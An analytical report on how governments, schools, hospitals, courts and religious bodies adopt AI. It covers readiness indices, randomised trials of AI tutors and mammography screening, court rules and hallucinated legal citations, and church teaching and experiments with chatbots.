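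### Computers in public offices

These studies measure adoption by firms, households or whole countries, so they reveal little about how quickly governments changed their own work. A figure for telephones per person, for example, includes those on ministers' desks but does not count them separately. Evidence about governments comes mostly from individual cases, and the few discussed here are all American.

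The US Government Printing Office adopted electric motors early. Devine quotes a 1901 report that electric drive had allowed the office to add forty presses without enlarging the building. At that time, electric motors supplied at most about a tenth of the country's factory power. But the office was following other printers, who wanted clean, steady power that was easy to control. In 1889, printing and publishing already had more than a quarter of the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing.

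US public bodies adopted data processing at very different times. Census officials used punched-card machines to count the population in 1890, and the Census Bureau received one of the first commercial computers, a UNIVAC, in 1951. The Internal Revenue Service began moving its records to a central computer in the early 1960s. Federal courts did not adopt electronic filing widely until the early 2000s.

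Competition can't explain these differences, since none of the three had a rival. Expected gain explains the order fairly well. A census repeats the same simple count millions of times, and tax returns also arrive in huge numbers in a standard form. Court papers vary more, and each court handles far fewer of them. Courts also needed rules on what would count as a signature, an original document and a filing on time before lawyers could safely send papers electronically. Electronic filing hardly threatened judges' authority, because they still decided the cases.

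The Internal Revenue Service also shows that an early start can become a burden. Its master file of individual taxpayers dates from the 1960s and was still in use some sixty years later, after costly attempts to replace it. Like a steam-powered factory, the old system worked, and any replacement had to take over without interrupting tax collection. Ranking institutions by first use would put the tax authority well ahead of the courts but would not show this later difficulty.

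### How much room the records leave for threatened authority

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that a country that makes heavy use of one technology usually makes heavy use of the others. This suggests that general conditions such as income and schooling matter more than what each invention threatens. If fear of particular technologies explained most of the differences between countries, governments would allow harmless inventions quickly and dangerous ones slowly, and countries' rankings would change a great deal from one technology to the next.

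In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, differences between technologies account for 54 per cent of the variation in adoption lags, differences between countries for 18 per cent, and the overlap between the two for 11 per cent. The remaining 17 per cent is a rough estimate of how much is left to explain. It covers cases in which a country was unusually fast or slow to adopt a particular technology, and would include the effects of selective bans as well as measurement errors and accidents of geography.

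This counts against selective resistance more than against Acemoglu and Robinson's political replacement effect. A ruler who fears all economic change, as some of those who held back railways seem to have done, would delay every technology, so his influence would appear as a difference between countries. The records cannot show whether a country adopted technologies slowly because of such a ruler or because it was poor and had few schools.

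The choice of technologies also matters, because most of the 15 in the study are ones that few rulers have had reason to fear, such as steel furnaces and hospital scanners. The study does not include printing. Threats to authority could therefore explain little about the adoption of technology in general and still explain a good deal about the adoption of the press, the telegraph and the internet.

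A country's position can also change within a few decades. Japan's adoption lag for steamships was similar to Latin America's. After the Meiji government took power in the late 1860s and set out to industrialise, Japan's lags for nineteenth-century technologies became similar to those of other industrialised countries. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones sooner than Latin America. Foreign pressure is a plausible cause of Japan's change, since its rulers had seen an American fleet arrive in Tokyo Bay, but the adoption records show only when the change happened.

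## AI readiness scores and trials of AI in schools and hospitals

AI is too new for economists to date each country's adoption from a century of records, as they can for the telephone, so several organisations publish readiness indices. These rank countries by indicators thought to show how well prepared they are. Governments use the rankings to plan budgets and strategies, although a high score may not lead to better use of AI. Randomised trials in schools and hospitals cover far fewer places, but they measure what happens after people get the technology.

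### How Oxford Insights scores governments

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) at the British consultancy Oxford Insights scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars, for the latest Government AI Readiness Index. Policy capacity covers national AI plans, the resources behind them and international cooperation. Governance covers principles and rules for AI, and infrastructure covers computing power and data. Public sector adoption includes online services and the government's own use of AI. Development and diffusion covers the AI industry, skilled workers and use by businesses and researchers. Resilience covers preparation for social, economic and security risks.

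The United States leads with 88.36 points out of 100, followed by France (80.81) and the United Kingdom (77.75). Eritrea, South Sudan and Guinea-Bissau come last.

The pillars do not count equally. The weights in the table reproduce the published totals to within 0.01 points.

| Pillar | Weight | Estonia's score | Points towards total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 96.00 | 9.60 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 54.29 | 13.57 |
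| Governance | 15% | 90.00 | 13.50 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 99.63 | 14.94 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 46.01 | 11.50 |
| Resilience | 10% | 64.38 | 6.44 |
| Total (added before rounding) | 100% | | 69.56 |

Estonia ranks 21st, 0.01 points ahead of Brazil. It has the world's highest score for public sector adoption, but half of the total comes from two pillars, "infrastructure" and "development and diffusion", where a country of about 1.4 million people is at a disadvantage. If all six pillars had equal weight, Estonia would score 75.05 and rank 14th. If those two pillars were removed and the other four kept their relative weights, it would score 88.97 and rank third, behind Denmark and France.

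Estonia is an extreme case, and equal weights would leave the top three countries in the same order. But the weights matter a good deal in the study of institutions, because a court or tax office can rent computing power and buy AI models from abroad. Its readiness therefore depends less on whether its country has data centres and AI companies.

Some scores also depend on how much a government reveals. China scores 49 for public sector adoption, compared with Albania's 69. Iida and colleagues believe China's overall rank of eighth is probably too low, because outsiders can learn little about its government's projects.

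Another weakness is that a country can score high on policy capacity while trailing on other measures. Egypt scores 100 for policy capacity and Switzerland 39, though Switzerland is far ahead on infrastructure and on development and diffusion. A perfect policy score would lift Switzerland from 26th place to 14th. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) warns that governments have an incentive to "invest for the index" by publishing strategies and setting up showcase institutions that may do little for the public.

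Ranks can change for reasons unrelated to a government's actions. Oxford Insights replaced the first version of this edition within weeks because it contained incorrect scores. Using that version, Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* that the country ranked 49th, but the corrected version ranks it 43rd. China's rise from 23rd in the 2024 edition to eighth is also hard to interpret, because Oxford Insights had changed its question from whether a government could use AI in public services to how far it could harness AI to benefit the public.

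### What goes into the IMF's score

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) designed its *AI Preparedness Index* (AIPI) to measure how prepared economies are to adopt AI, not to invent it. As of 2023, the index covered 174 economies. The score is a simple average of four components: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics.

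IMF staff first convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If internet use ranged from 10% to 100% of people, a country at 64% would score 54/90, or 0.6. Staff then average the indicators within each component.

This method gives some indicators much more weight than others. Digital infrastructure has ten indicators, including fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post, so each contributes 2.5 per cent of the total. Regulation and ethics has only two, neither of which deals specifically with AI. One is a survey question about how well the law adapts to digital business, and the other combines government effectiveness with citizens' ability to hold their government to account. If the two count equally, each contributes 12.5 per cent, five times as much as an infrastructure indicator.

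According to Khan Global Studies' *AI Preparedness Index* (2024), Singapore (0.80), Denmark (0.78) and the United States (0.77) scored highest when the index was launched, and the Central African Republic (0.18), Afghanistan (0.13) and South Sudan (0.11) scored lowest. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the scores of Afghanistan, South Sudan and seven other economies because each had less than a quarter of the data for one of the components. Taiwan, a leading maker of advanced chips, also lost its score. The IMF advises against using the index for rankings, partly because several indicators are based on people's opinions.

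### Whether the indices measure the same thing

If several indices rank countries in much the same way, they may reflect a real underlying ability, which Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues call latent capacity. They compared the 2023 Oxford index with the IMF's index, a set of measures from Stanford University's AI Index, the United Nations' e-government index, and broadband subscriptions. About 149 countries had data for all five.

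Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues measured agreement among five scores with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the scores rise and fall together. For *k* scores with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Their alpha of 0.93 implies an average correlation of about 0.73. A single underlying factor accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation.

Levy Yeyati found much less agreement, with an average correlation of 0.47 across five indices and 0.33 across seven. The two studies chose different measures. Levy Yeyati included indices of commercial AI, research and respect for human rights, some of which cover only a few dozen countries. A country can do well on those measures without an efficient government. Estonia ranks fifth on the IMF's index but 32nd on Tortoise Media's, which emphasises start-ups and investment. Both studies found that the Oxford and IMF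 indices agree closely, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.93.

The Oxford and IMF scores therefore seem to measure something real, but it may be general digital development rather than readiness for AI. Broadband subscriptions fit the same pattern, even though having broadband is not the same as being able to evaluate AI.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also examined whether readiness goes with better government. Readiness accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in their main outcome, the UN's e-government index. Much of that is unsurprising because both measures include factors such as infrastructure and education. Readiness had a correlation of about 0.65 with political stability, which is a more independent measure.

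The relationship almost disappeared when Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues compared each country with itself between 2019 and 2023. Countries whose readiness scores rose did not then make noticeably larger gains in e-government. Adopting a first national AI strategy also had small and statistically uncertain effects. Five years may be too short to see a benefit, particularly as the UN updates its index only every two years. The researchers conclude that readiness is a foundation for future influence rather than a proven cause of it. That may be right, but it is hard to test without specifying when the influence should appear, because a country that never uses its capacity fits the idea as well as one that eventually does.

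### Scores compared with use

Microsoft, which sells AI products, publishes estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code). The estimates cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 the worldwide share was 18.8 per cent, up from 17.8 per cent in the first.

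| Country | Rank on the Oxford index | Working-age people using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 33.0% |
| South Korea | 5 | 40.6% |
| Singapore | 7 | 64.3% |
| Japan | 14 | 24.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 70.1% or 73.3% |
| Thailand | 34 | 13.4% |

The lower figure for the Emirates comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and the higher one from a Thai-language summary of Microsoft's report by InfoQuest (2026). By either figure, the Emirates rank first for use, while the United States ranks 21st. Journalists singled out most of these countries because they were leading or changing quickly, so the table can't show how well scores predict use across all 147 economies. It does show that the country with the highest readiness score can have fairly modest use.

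Like the earlier counts of telephones, these figures do not separate institutions' own uptake from use by the public. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* comes closer to measuring institutions' uptake. Its survey of 60 economies found that officials often use AI informally and for individual tasks, and that access has spread faster than official guidance. A government in this position has many AI users but has hardly begun to adapt its work. Governments also reported problems with data quality, skills, privacy, old computer systems and oversight.

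### Income and institutions

According to IT之家, 28.8 per cent of working-age people use generative AI in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 16.2 per cent in the Global South. Income probably explains much of this gap, since people need electricity, a device and an affordable internet connection. It explains less of the variation among rich countries, since the share of users is nearly twice as high in Singapore as in the United States. We can't attribute the rest of that difference to Singapore's institutions, because Singapore is also a single dense city with excellent connections.

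The scores partly reflect income. Levy Yeyati describes their correlations with income per person as mostly weak, but for innovation and research they are 0.01 for Stanford's measure, 0.59 for Oxford's and 0.70 for the IMF's. A correlation of 0.70 means that income accounts for about half of the variation. Stanford's figure may be low because its index covers only 36 countries, many of them rich.

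Income does not fully determine the scores. Rwanda, a low-income country, ranks 74th on the Oxford index, while oil-producing Equatorial Guinea, which has several times Rwanda's income per person, ranks 187th. Their infrastructure scores are fairly close, at 34 and 28, but Rwanda scores 79 for governance and Equatorial Guinea 19. This suggests that a government's choices can greatly affect its score. The index does not measure whether Rwanda's ministries get more out of AI than Equatorial Guinea's.

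A World Bank analysis compares countries' IMF scores for AI readiness with the scores expected from their economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated their products are. Twenty-four economies score higher than expected, including Singapore, Denmark and Japan but not the United States or Switzerland. Good institutions could explain the difference, but so could wealth, since equally complex economies can differ in income. A clearer test would compare countries with similar incomes, measuring their institutions before generative AI arrived and recording which governments later changed how they worked.

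### Three trials of AI tutors

In trials, researchers deal with the problem of income by assigning the technology at random, so the groups with and without it start out alike on average. In 2026 three randomised trials of AI tutors, programs that answer students' questions and guide them through exercises, produced very different results.

The most encouraging result came from Sierra Leone, where teachers led pupils in using an AI tutor based on Google's Gemini model for eight weeks. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026) that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind equates this with more than a year of typical progress, but where pupils normally learn little in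 a year, even a modest gain can equal a year's progress. The strongest pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened differences within classes. Google also has a commercial interest in the result.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor added. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the AI tutor.

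A trial can fail to detect a useful tool's benefit if few students use it. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.26 standard deviations among students who use it, but only one student in ten does. The average gain among all students with access is then 0.026 standard deviations, which most trials are too small to detect. So although the Tennessee result is good evidence that providing a tutor is not enough to get students to use it, it is weak evidence about how much regular users would learn.

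The third result comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Low use cannot explain this drop, because grades should have stayed about the same if students had ignored the tutor. Some students may have used it to do work they needed to practise themselves, or instructors may have taught differently once it was available. Final grades can also include coursework, attendance and an instructor's judgement, so they measure learning less directly than a common test does.

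AI tutors may well work when teachers organise their use and fail when students are left alone with them, which would fit the skills argument from electricity and computers. The trials don't establish this, because they also differed in the students' ages, the software, the length of use and the measure of success. A tutor may add more in a school with few books and large classes than at an American university where students can already get help elsewhere. In that case the difference in results would come from expected gain, even if the university were much better organised.

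### AI in Swedish breast screening

AI has had more consistent success in hospitals. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Half had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each breast X-ray. For the other half, an AI system gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Most of these examinations then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

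The main results depend on the number of cancers that radiologists found at screening and the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found more cancers without causing more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that it also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

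Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have harmed the patient. The trial is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists find more cancers with less work, but it has not yet shown how many women benefit from the earlier diagnosis.

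Sweden already had much of what the AI system needed. Its screening programme invited women regularly, stored their X-rays digitally and had a fixed procedure for reading them. Researchers could use medical records to count the cancers that screening had missed, whereas many schools could not count a pupil's misunderstandings in this way. These complements probably helped, but the trial could not test whether they were necessary, because it randomly assigned women rather than hospitals and both groups were screened by the same well-organised programme.

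### A trial that would isolate readiness

The four trials differ in their tools, users and outcomes, so we cannot attribute their different results to institutions alone. To measure the effect of readiness, researchers would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same.

They could do this by randomly assigning schools to four groups. The first would carry on as usual, and the second would get an AI tutor with no further help. The third would get teacher training, scheduled sessions and technical support, but use ordinary exercises. The fourth would get both the support and the tutor. All the schools would teach the same subject to the same age group and set the same test. The two groups with the tutor would also have to use the same version of it, because developers often update AI models during a school year.

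The next table gives invented results, as gains in standard deviations over the first group.

| | Without the tutor | With the tutor | Gain from the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual organisation | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Training, scheduled sessions and support | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

In this example, preparation raises the gain from the tutor by 0.18, from 0.03 to 0.21. A simpler trial that compared only the two groups with tutors would overstate this effect as 0.23, because it would include the 0.05 that comes from better teaching without AI. Records of how long each student used the tutor could show whether preparation led to more use or to better use.

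Such a trial would be expensive because researchers would need about four times as many schools to measure the 0.18 as precisely as an ordinary two-group trial measures the effect of a tutor. In a hospital version, researchers could give every clinic the same AI system and randomly choose which ones also got help reorganising their work.

Even a large trial could test only the kinds of readiness that researchers can provide within a year or two, mainly skills and organisation. Researchers could hardly choose at random which schools have a rival, or in which schools an AI tutor threatens the head teacher's authority. The results also would not apply to a government's ability to test AI models or regulate how others use them.

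The same trial could test whether readiness scores predict how much a school gains from the tutor. Researchers would have to score each school before assigning the tutor, and they would need a new index because the Oxford and IMF indices score whole countries.

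## How courts and religious bodies have responded to AI

Judges and clergy have a particular reason to be wary of AI. Much of their authority rests on interpreting texts, and chatbots will now interpret a statute or scripture for anyone who asks. The evidence of their response is mainly court rules, judgments and religious statements, which record institutions' public decisions but don't cover most private use of AI.

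### Rules in three court systems

Courts have to decide what lawyers and litigants may do with AI, how judges may use it, and how to assess evidence that AI has produced or faked. The table shows how far three court systems have got in settling these questions.

| | England and Wales | US federal courts | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' use | No general duty to disclose; a declaration for trial witness statements proposed in February 2026 | Individual judges' orders since 2023, but no national rule | Federal Court has required a declaration of AI-generated content since December 2023 |
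| Judges' use | Guidance since December 2023, revised in April and October 2025 | Interim national guidance since July 2025 | National guidelines, updated in October 2026 |
| AI evidence | A warning about deepfakes in the judges' guidance | Two draft rules, both on hold | Draft civil rules in Ontario |

The first guidance for English judges came about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first national guidance for US federal judges came more than two and a half years after the release. Individual US judges were much quicker, because a federal judge can issue an order for their own courtroom without waiting for a committee. By May 2023, one in Texas was requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI.

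Canadian courts are still adding to their rules on AI. The Canadian Judicial Council has released an updated document to help federally appointed judges with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). An Ontario committee is drafting civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

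Lawyers began using AI without waiting for these responses. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that 96 per cent of summer associates in a 2026 survey used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Summer associates are law students working briefly at firms, so the figure is a poor guide to older lawyers, but it suggests that almost everyone now entering American practice has used AI.

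### Invented cases

The courts' most visible problem with AI is hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false information, such as a citation to a case that never happened. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Charlotin, collects court decisions that deal with such material. An early entry concerns an unrepresented litigant in Manchester in May 2023. A month later, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them partly because they had stood by the cases instead of correcting them.

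*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases of such hallucinations by November 2026. The number per quarter fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 in the fourth by then. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts.

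The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds many decisions weeks or months after judges issue them. Vaquill, a legal software company, counted 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October. The total grew by 150 in about six weeks, but only 117 cases dated from the whole of the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. The recent figures will keep rising as Charlotin finds more decisions.

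Errors may also be getting harder to spot. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer whose filing cited real cases but attributed invented quotations to them. When someone pointed this out, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct what he had said about the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had adopted a written AI policy and trained over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the court did not penalise the firm.

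British figures give less reason for optimism. In February 2025, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of only two or three UK cases and expected better technology to solve the problem. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had 100 entries by October 2026, though some are only suspected or disputed and two may concern the same judgment. A narrower search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

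People without lawyers account for 64 per cent of Lee's entries, and lawyers or their firms for 18 per cent. The rest are mixed or unclear. The American pattern is similar. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, is not surprised that people who cannot afford a lawyer rely on free or cheap AI tools. Lee points out that these shares do not show which group makes mistakes more often, since nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. The shares may also reflect who gets caught, because an experienced barrister is likely to notice when an opponent cites an imaginary case, while two unrepresented people may both miss the error.

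Counts of this kind cover only AI errors that a judge wrote about. They leave out accurate work, errors nobody noticed, cases that settled before judgment, and false citations that a judge ignored without comment. Some users may not realise that they have used AI, and a duty to disclose it would do little about their mistakes. In one 2026 case a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI response to an internet search, according to guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

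### Who the English rules would cover

English courts have so far relied on people to take responsibility for the documents they submit. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), lawyers who have used AI responsibly generally need not mention it, but they must ensure that their material is accurate however they produced it.

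The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, proposed one exception, for witness statements. In its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the Council welcomes AI as a way to cut costs and widen access to justice, provided that it does not damage confidence in the law. But lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. For most other documents, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, it would be enough for a named lawyer to take professional responsibility. The distinction makes sense because a witness statement should record what someone remembers, and AI can change that account while improving its wording.

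The Law Gazette notes that the interim report does not cover litigants in person (people without lawyers). The proposals would therefore leave out the group behind nearly two-thirds of Lee's entries. They would also miss people such as a police officer whose case Bot Mutiny describes. The officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice, though it refused the offender's application to challenge his sentence. A search for fake citations would not have caught this, because a victim's statement does not need to cite law.

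### Judges' own use

UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, surveyed judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court staff in 96 countries and published the results in 2024. Of 563 respondents, 44 per cent had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. People interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, and the survey mixed judges with other professions, so 44 per cent is not a reliable estimate for judges. Even so, the gap between the two figures shows that use had spread ahead of official advice.

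English judges may use AI to summarise long texts, prepare presentations and deal with email, meetings and other administration. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises them against using it for legal research they cannot check, or for legal analysis, because it considers the reasoning of public chatbots unconvincing. That assessment describes chatbots as they were in October 2025. The same guidance lists signs that a litigant may have used AI, including American spelling and unfamiliar cases, and these also become less useful as the models improve. A court that evaluates AI only once will soon be relying on an outdated assessment. The judiciary, however, has revised its guidance twice in two years, and the April 2025 version had a section on Copilot Chat, which judges could use on their official accounts.

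The guidance makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It also restates an old principle that judges do not generally have to describe the research behind a judgment, including any help from a judicial assistant. Outsiders therefore cannot use judgments to measure how often judges use AI.

In July 2025, US federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including invented quotations. The judges later told a senator that an intern and a law clerk had used AI to draft the orders, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. This use of AI became public only because of the errors, and other judges' staff may have used the same tools without making mistakes, or without anyone noticing them. At the end of July, the courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that allowed judges and staff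 to use AI but warned them not to delegate the central work of deciding cases.

Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, reports on three judges who spoke at a conference run by Everlaw, a legal software company, about how their chambers use AI and what a judge should never delegate. They favoured practical safeguards over blanket bans. Judges who agree to speak at such an event are unlikely to be typical.

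### Whether courts can assess AI evidence

A court may need to assess AI even if no lawyer or judge in the case has used it. A prosecutor might offer a facial recognition match, or a litigant might claim that a recording is a deepfake. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes how the US federal judiciary has tried to prepare for both.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge admits an expert's opinion only if it would help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case. The rule clearly covers an expert who uses AI, but it may not cover an AI result introduced through a technician who ran the program but does not know how it works. A party could then avoid the test for experts by not calling one, and the other side could not cross-examine the program.

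The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same four requirements to AI output offered without an expert. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Most commentators thought the original phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using such evidence, particularly in criminal cases.

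In May 2026 the committee produced a narrower draft. A party offering AI evidence would have to warn the other side and would normally need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate, could be enough. If nobody could explain how the system worked, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert could show from such tests that it was rarely wrong.

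Deepfakes raise the different problem of whether an item is genuine. Suppose an employee offers a recording of a threat, and a colleague swears that the voice is their manager's. At present the judge admits the recording if a reasonable jury could believe the colleague, even if the judge thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that it is genuine. Under the committee's draft Rule 901(c), the manager would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, such as an analysis of the file. A bare accusation would not be enough, because otherwise anyone could make an opponent pay to prove that every video was real. The employee would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely genuine than not, so a 30 per cent chance would be too low.

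The committee has held this draft in reserve because courts have seen few deepfakes. In a survey of federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, only fifteen respondents said they had dealt with the issue. That is some evidence that disputes are rare, but the survey cannot count fakes that nobody challenged. Furman's report describes deepfakes as easy to make and hard to detect, so a low count of disputes is less reassuring than it would be for a problem that is easy to notice.

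Neither rule is close to taking effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years away. The committee planned an October symposium to ask technical experts whether the rules were needed, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were close to shelving the project. The committee has studied the problem for three years, but its procedure is slow and its members find the technology hard even to define. A rule written for the AI of 2025 could have been out of date before it took effect.

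### Religious teaching about AI

Religious bodies began publishing statements about AI before most of their followers had used a chatbot. In April 2019 the ethics commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, issued a set of evangelical principles for AI. Two months later the law committee of American Conservative Judaism approved a ruling by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on how Jewish law applies to AI and autonomous machines. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life followed in February 2020 with the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, a short set of principles that Microsoft and IBM signed. Muslim and Jewish leaders signed it in January 2023.

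The fullest Vatican statement of the next few years was *Antiqua et Nova*, a 117-paragraph note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. It argues that the word "intelligence" is misleading when applied to machines, because AI performs tasks without understanding the world as people do, through their bodies, relationships and search for truth. It concludes that people remain responsible for what they do with AI and should not present it as a person. The note applies these ideas to work, medicine, education, war and false information, but gives little practical advice on how the Church itself should use AI.

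Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has made AI a central theme. He chose his name partly in memory of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution. In January 2026, Leo XIV warned against chatbots that imitate human faces, voices and friendships. That May, his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, addressed the protection of human dignity in the age of AI. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching.

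The Southern Baptists, whose congregations govern themselves, published their principles ten months before the Rome Call, so centralised bodies do not always speak first. Centralisation matters more after a body has spoken. A pope can address teaching to every Catholic bishop and expect them to take it seriously, whereas a 2023 Southern Baptist resolution on AI did not bind any congregation.

Moral teaching about AI is also different from rules for a religious body's own staff. A body can say a great deal about autonomous weapons and still leave its clergy to decide whether to let a chatbot write to parishioners. Vatican City, which is a state as well as the seat of the Catholic Church, adopted guidelines on AI in its administration in December 2024. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, another highly centralised body, published principles for its own use of AI in March 2024,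 which include telling people when they are dealing with a machine.

### Preaching and advice

Local clergy began experimenting within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Joshua Franklin, a rabbi on Long Island, read his congregation a sermon in the winter of 2022–23 and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Some listeners had guessed that the author was a famous rabbi. When the congregation applauded, he told them he was afraid. In June 2023, more than 300 people attended a Protestant service in Fürth, Germany, where avatars on a screen delivered prayers and a sermon written almost entirely by ChatGPT. Some attendees found it impressive, and others thought it had no heart.

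Catholics have experimented too, despite their Church's hierarchy. In 2024 a chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, placed an AI image of Jesus in a confessional. Hundreds of visitors talked with it, but it did not offer the sacrament of confession. The same year Catholic Answers, a lay-run organisation in California, introduced an AI character dressed as a priest and called Father Justin. After users reported that it had offered them absolution, the forgiveness of sins that only a priest can give, the organisation removed the character's title and collar within days. It kept the chatbot, renamed "Justin", to answer questions about doctrine.

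Islam has no equivalent of the pope, and Sunni Muslims may consult any qualified scholar for a fatwa, an opinion on religious law. Many governments still run official fatwa services, and some adopted AI early. Dubai's religious affairs department launched an automated service in 2019 that answered questions about prayer. In August 2025 Egypt's state fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, held an international conference on training muftis, the scholars who issue fatwas, for the age of AI. Governments that already pay for religious advice have a reason to automate replies to the simplest questions, and they can choose which answers the system gives.

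These examples are poor evidence of ordinary practice because nearly all of them come from people who announced what they were doing. A minister who asks a chatbot for a sermon outline usually has no duty to tell anyone, and no opposing lawyer will check the sermon's quotations. In February 2026 Leo XIV urged the priests of Rome not to let AI write their homilies. He probably thought some were already doing so, but his warning doesn't show how many.

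### Does resistance protect the professional?

English judges acknowledge that a chatbot may be the only help some litigants get. Their guidance is to ask what checks the litigant has made and to explain that he or she is responsible for the result. The strictest English proposal applies to lawyers. If institutions resist AI mainly to protect their authority, their objections should be strongest where AI lets lay people do without a lawyer or a priest. Early modern lawyers who wanted to keep legal reasoning out of print objected for roughly that reason, but English judges have not responded to chatbots in the same way.

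Resistance is more evident when a company offers AI as a substitute for a lawyer. In January 2023 the American firm DoNotPay dropped a plan to have a chatbot advise a defendant through an earpiece during a traffic hearing, after its founder said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. Both lawyers and the public had an interest in stopping such a service. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused the company of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one, and the company paid $193,000 to settle.

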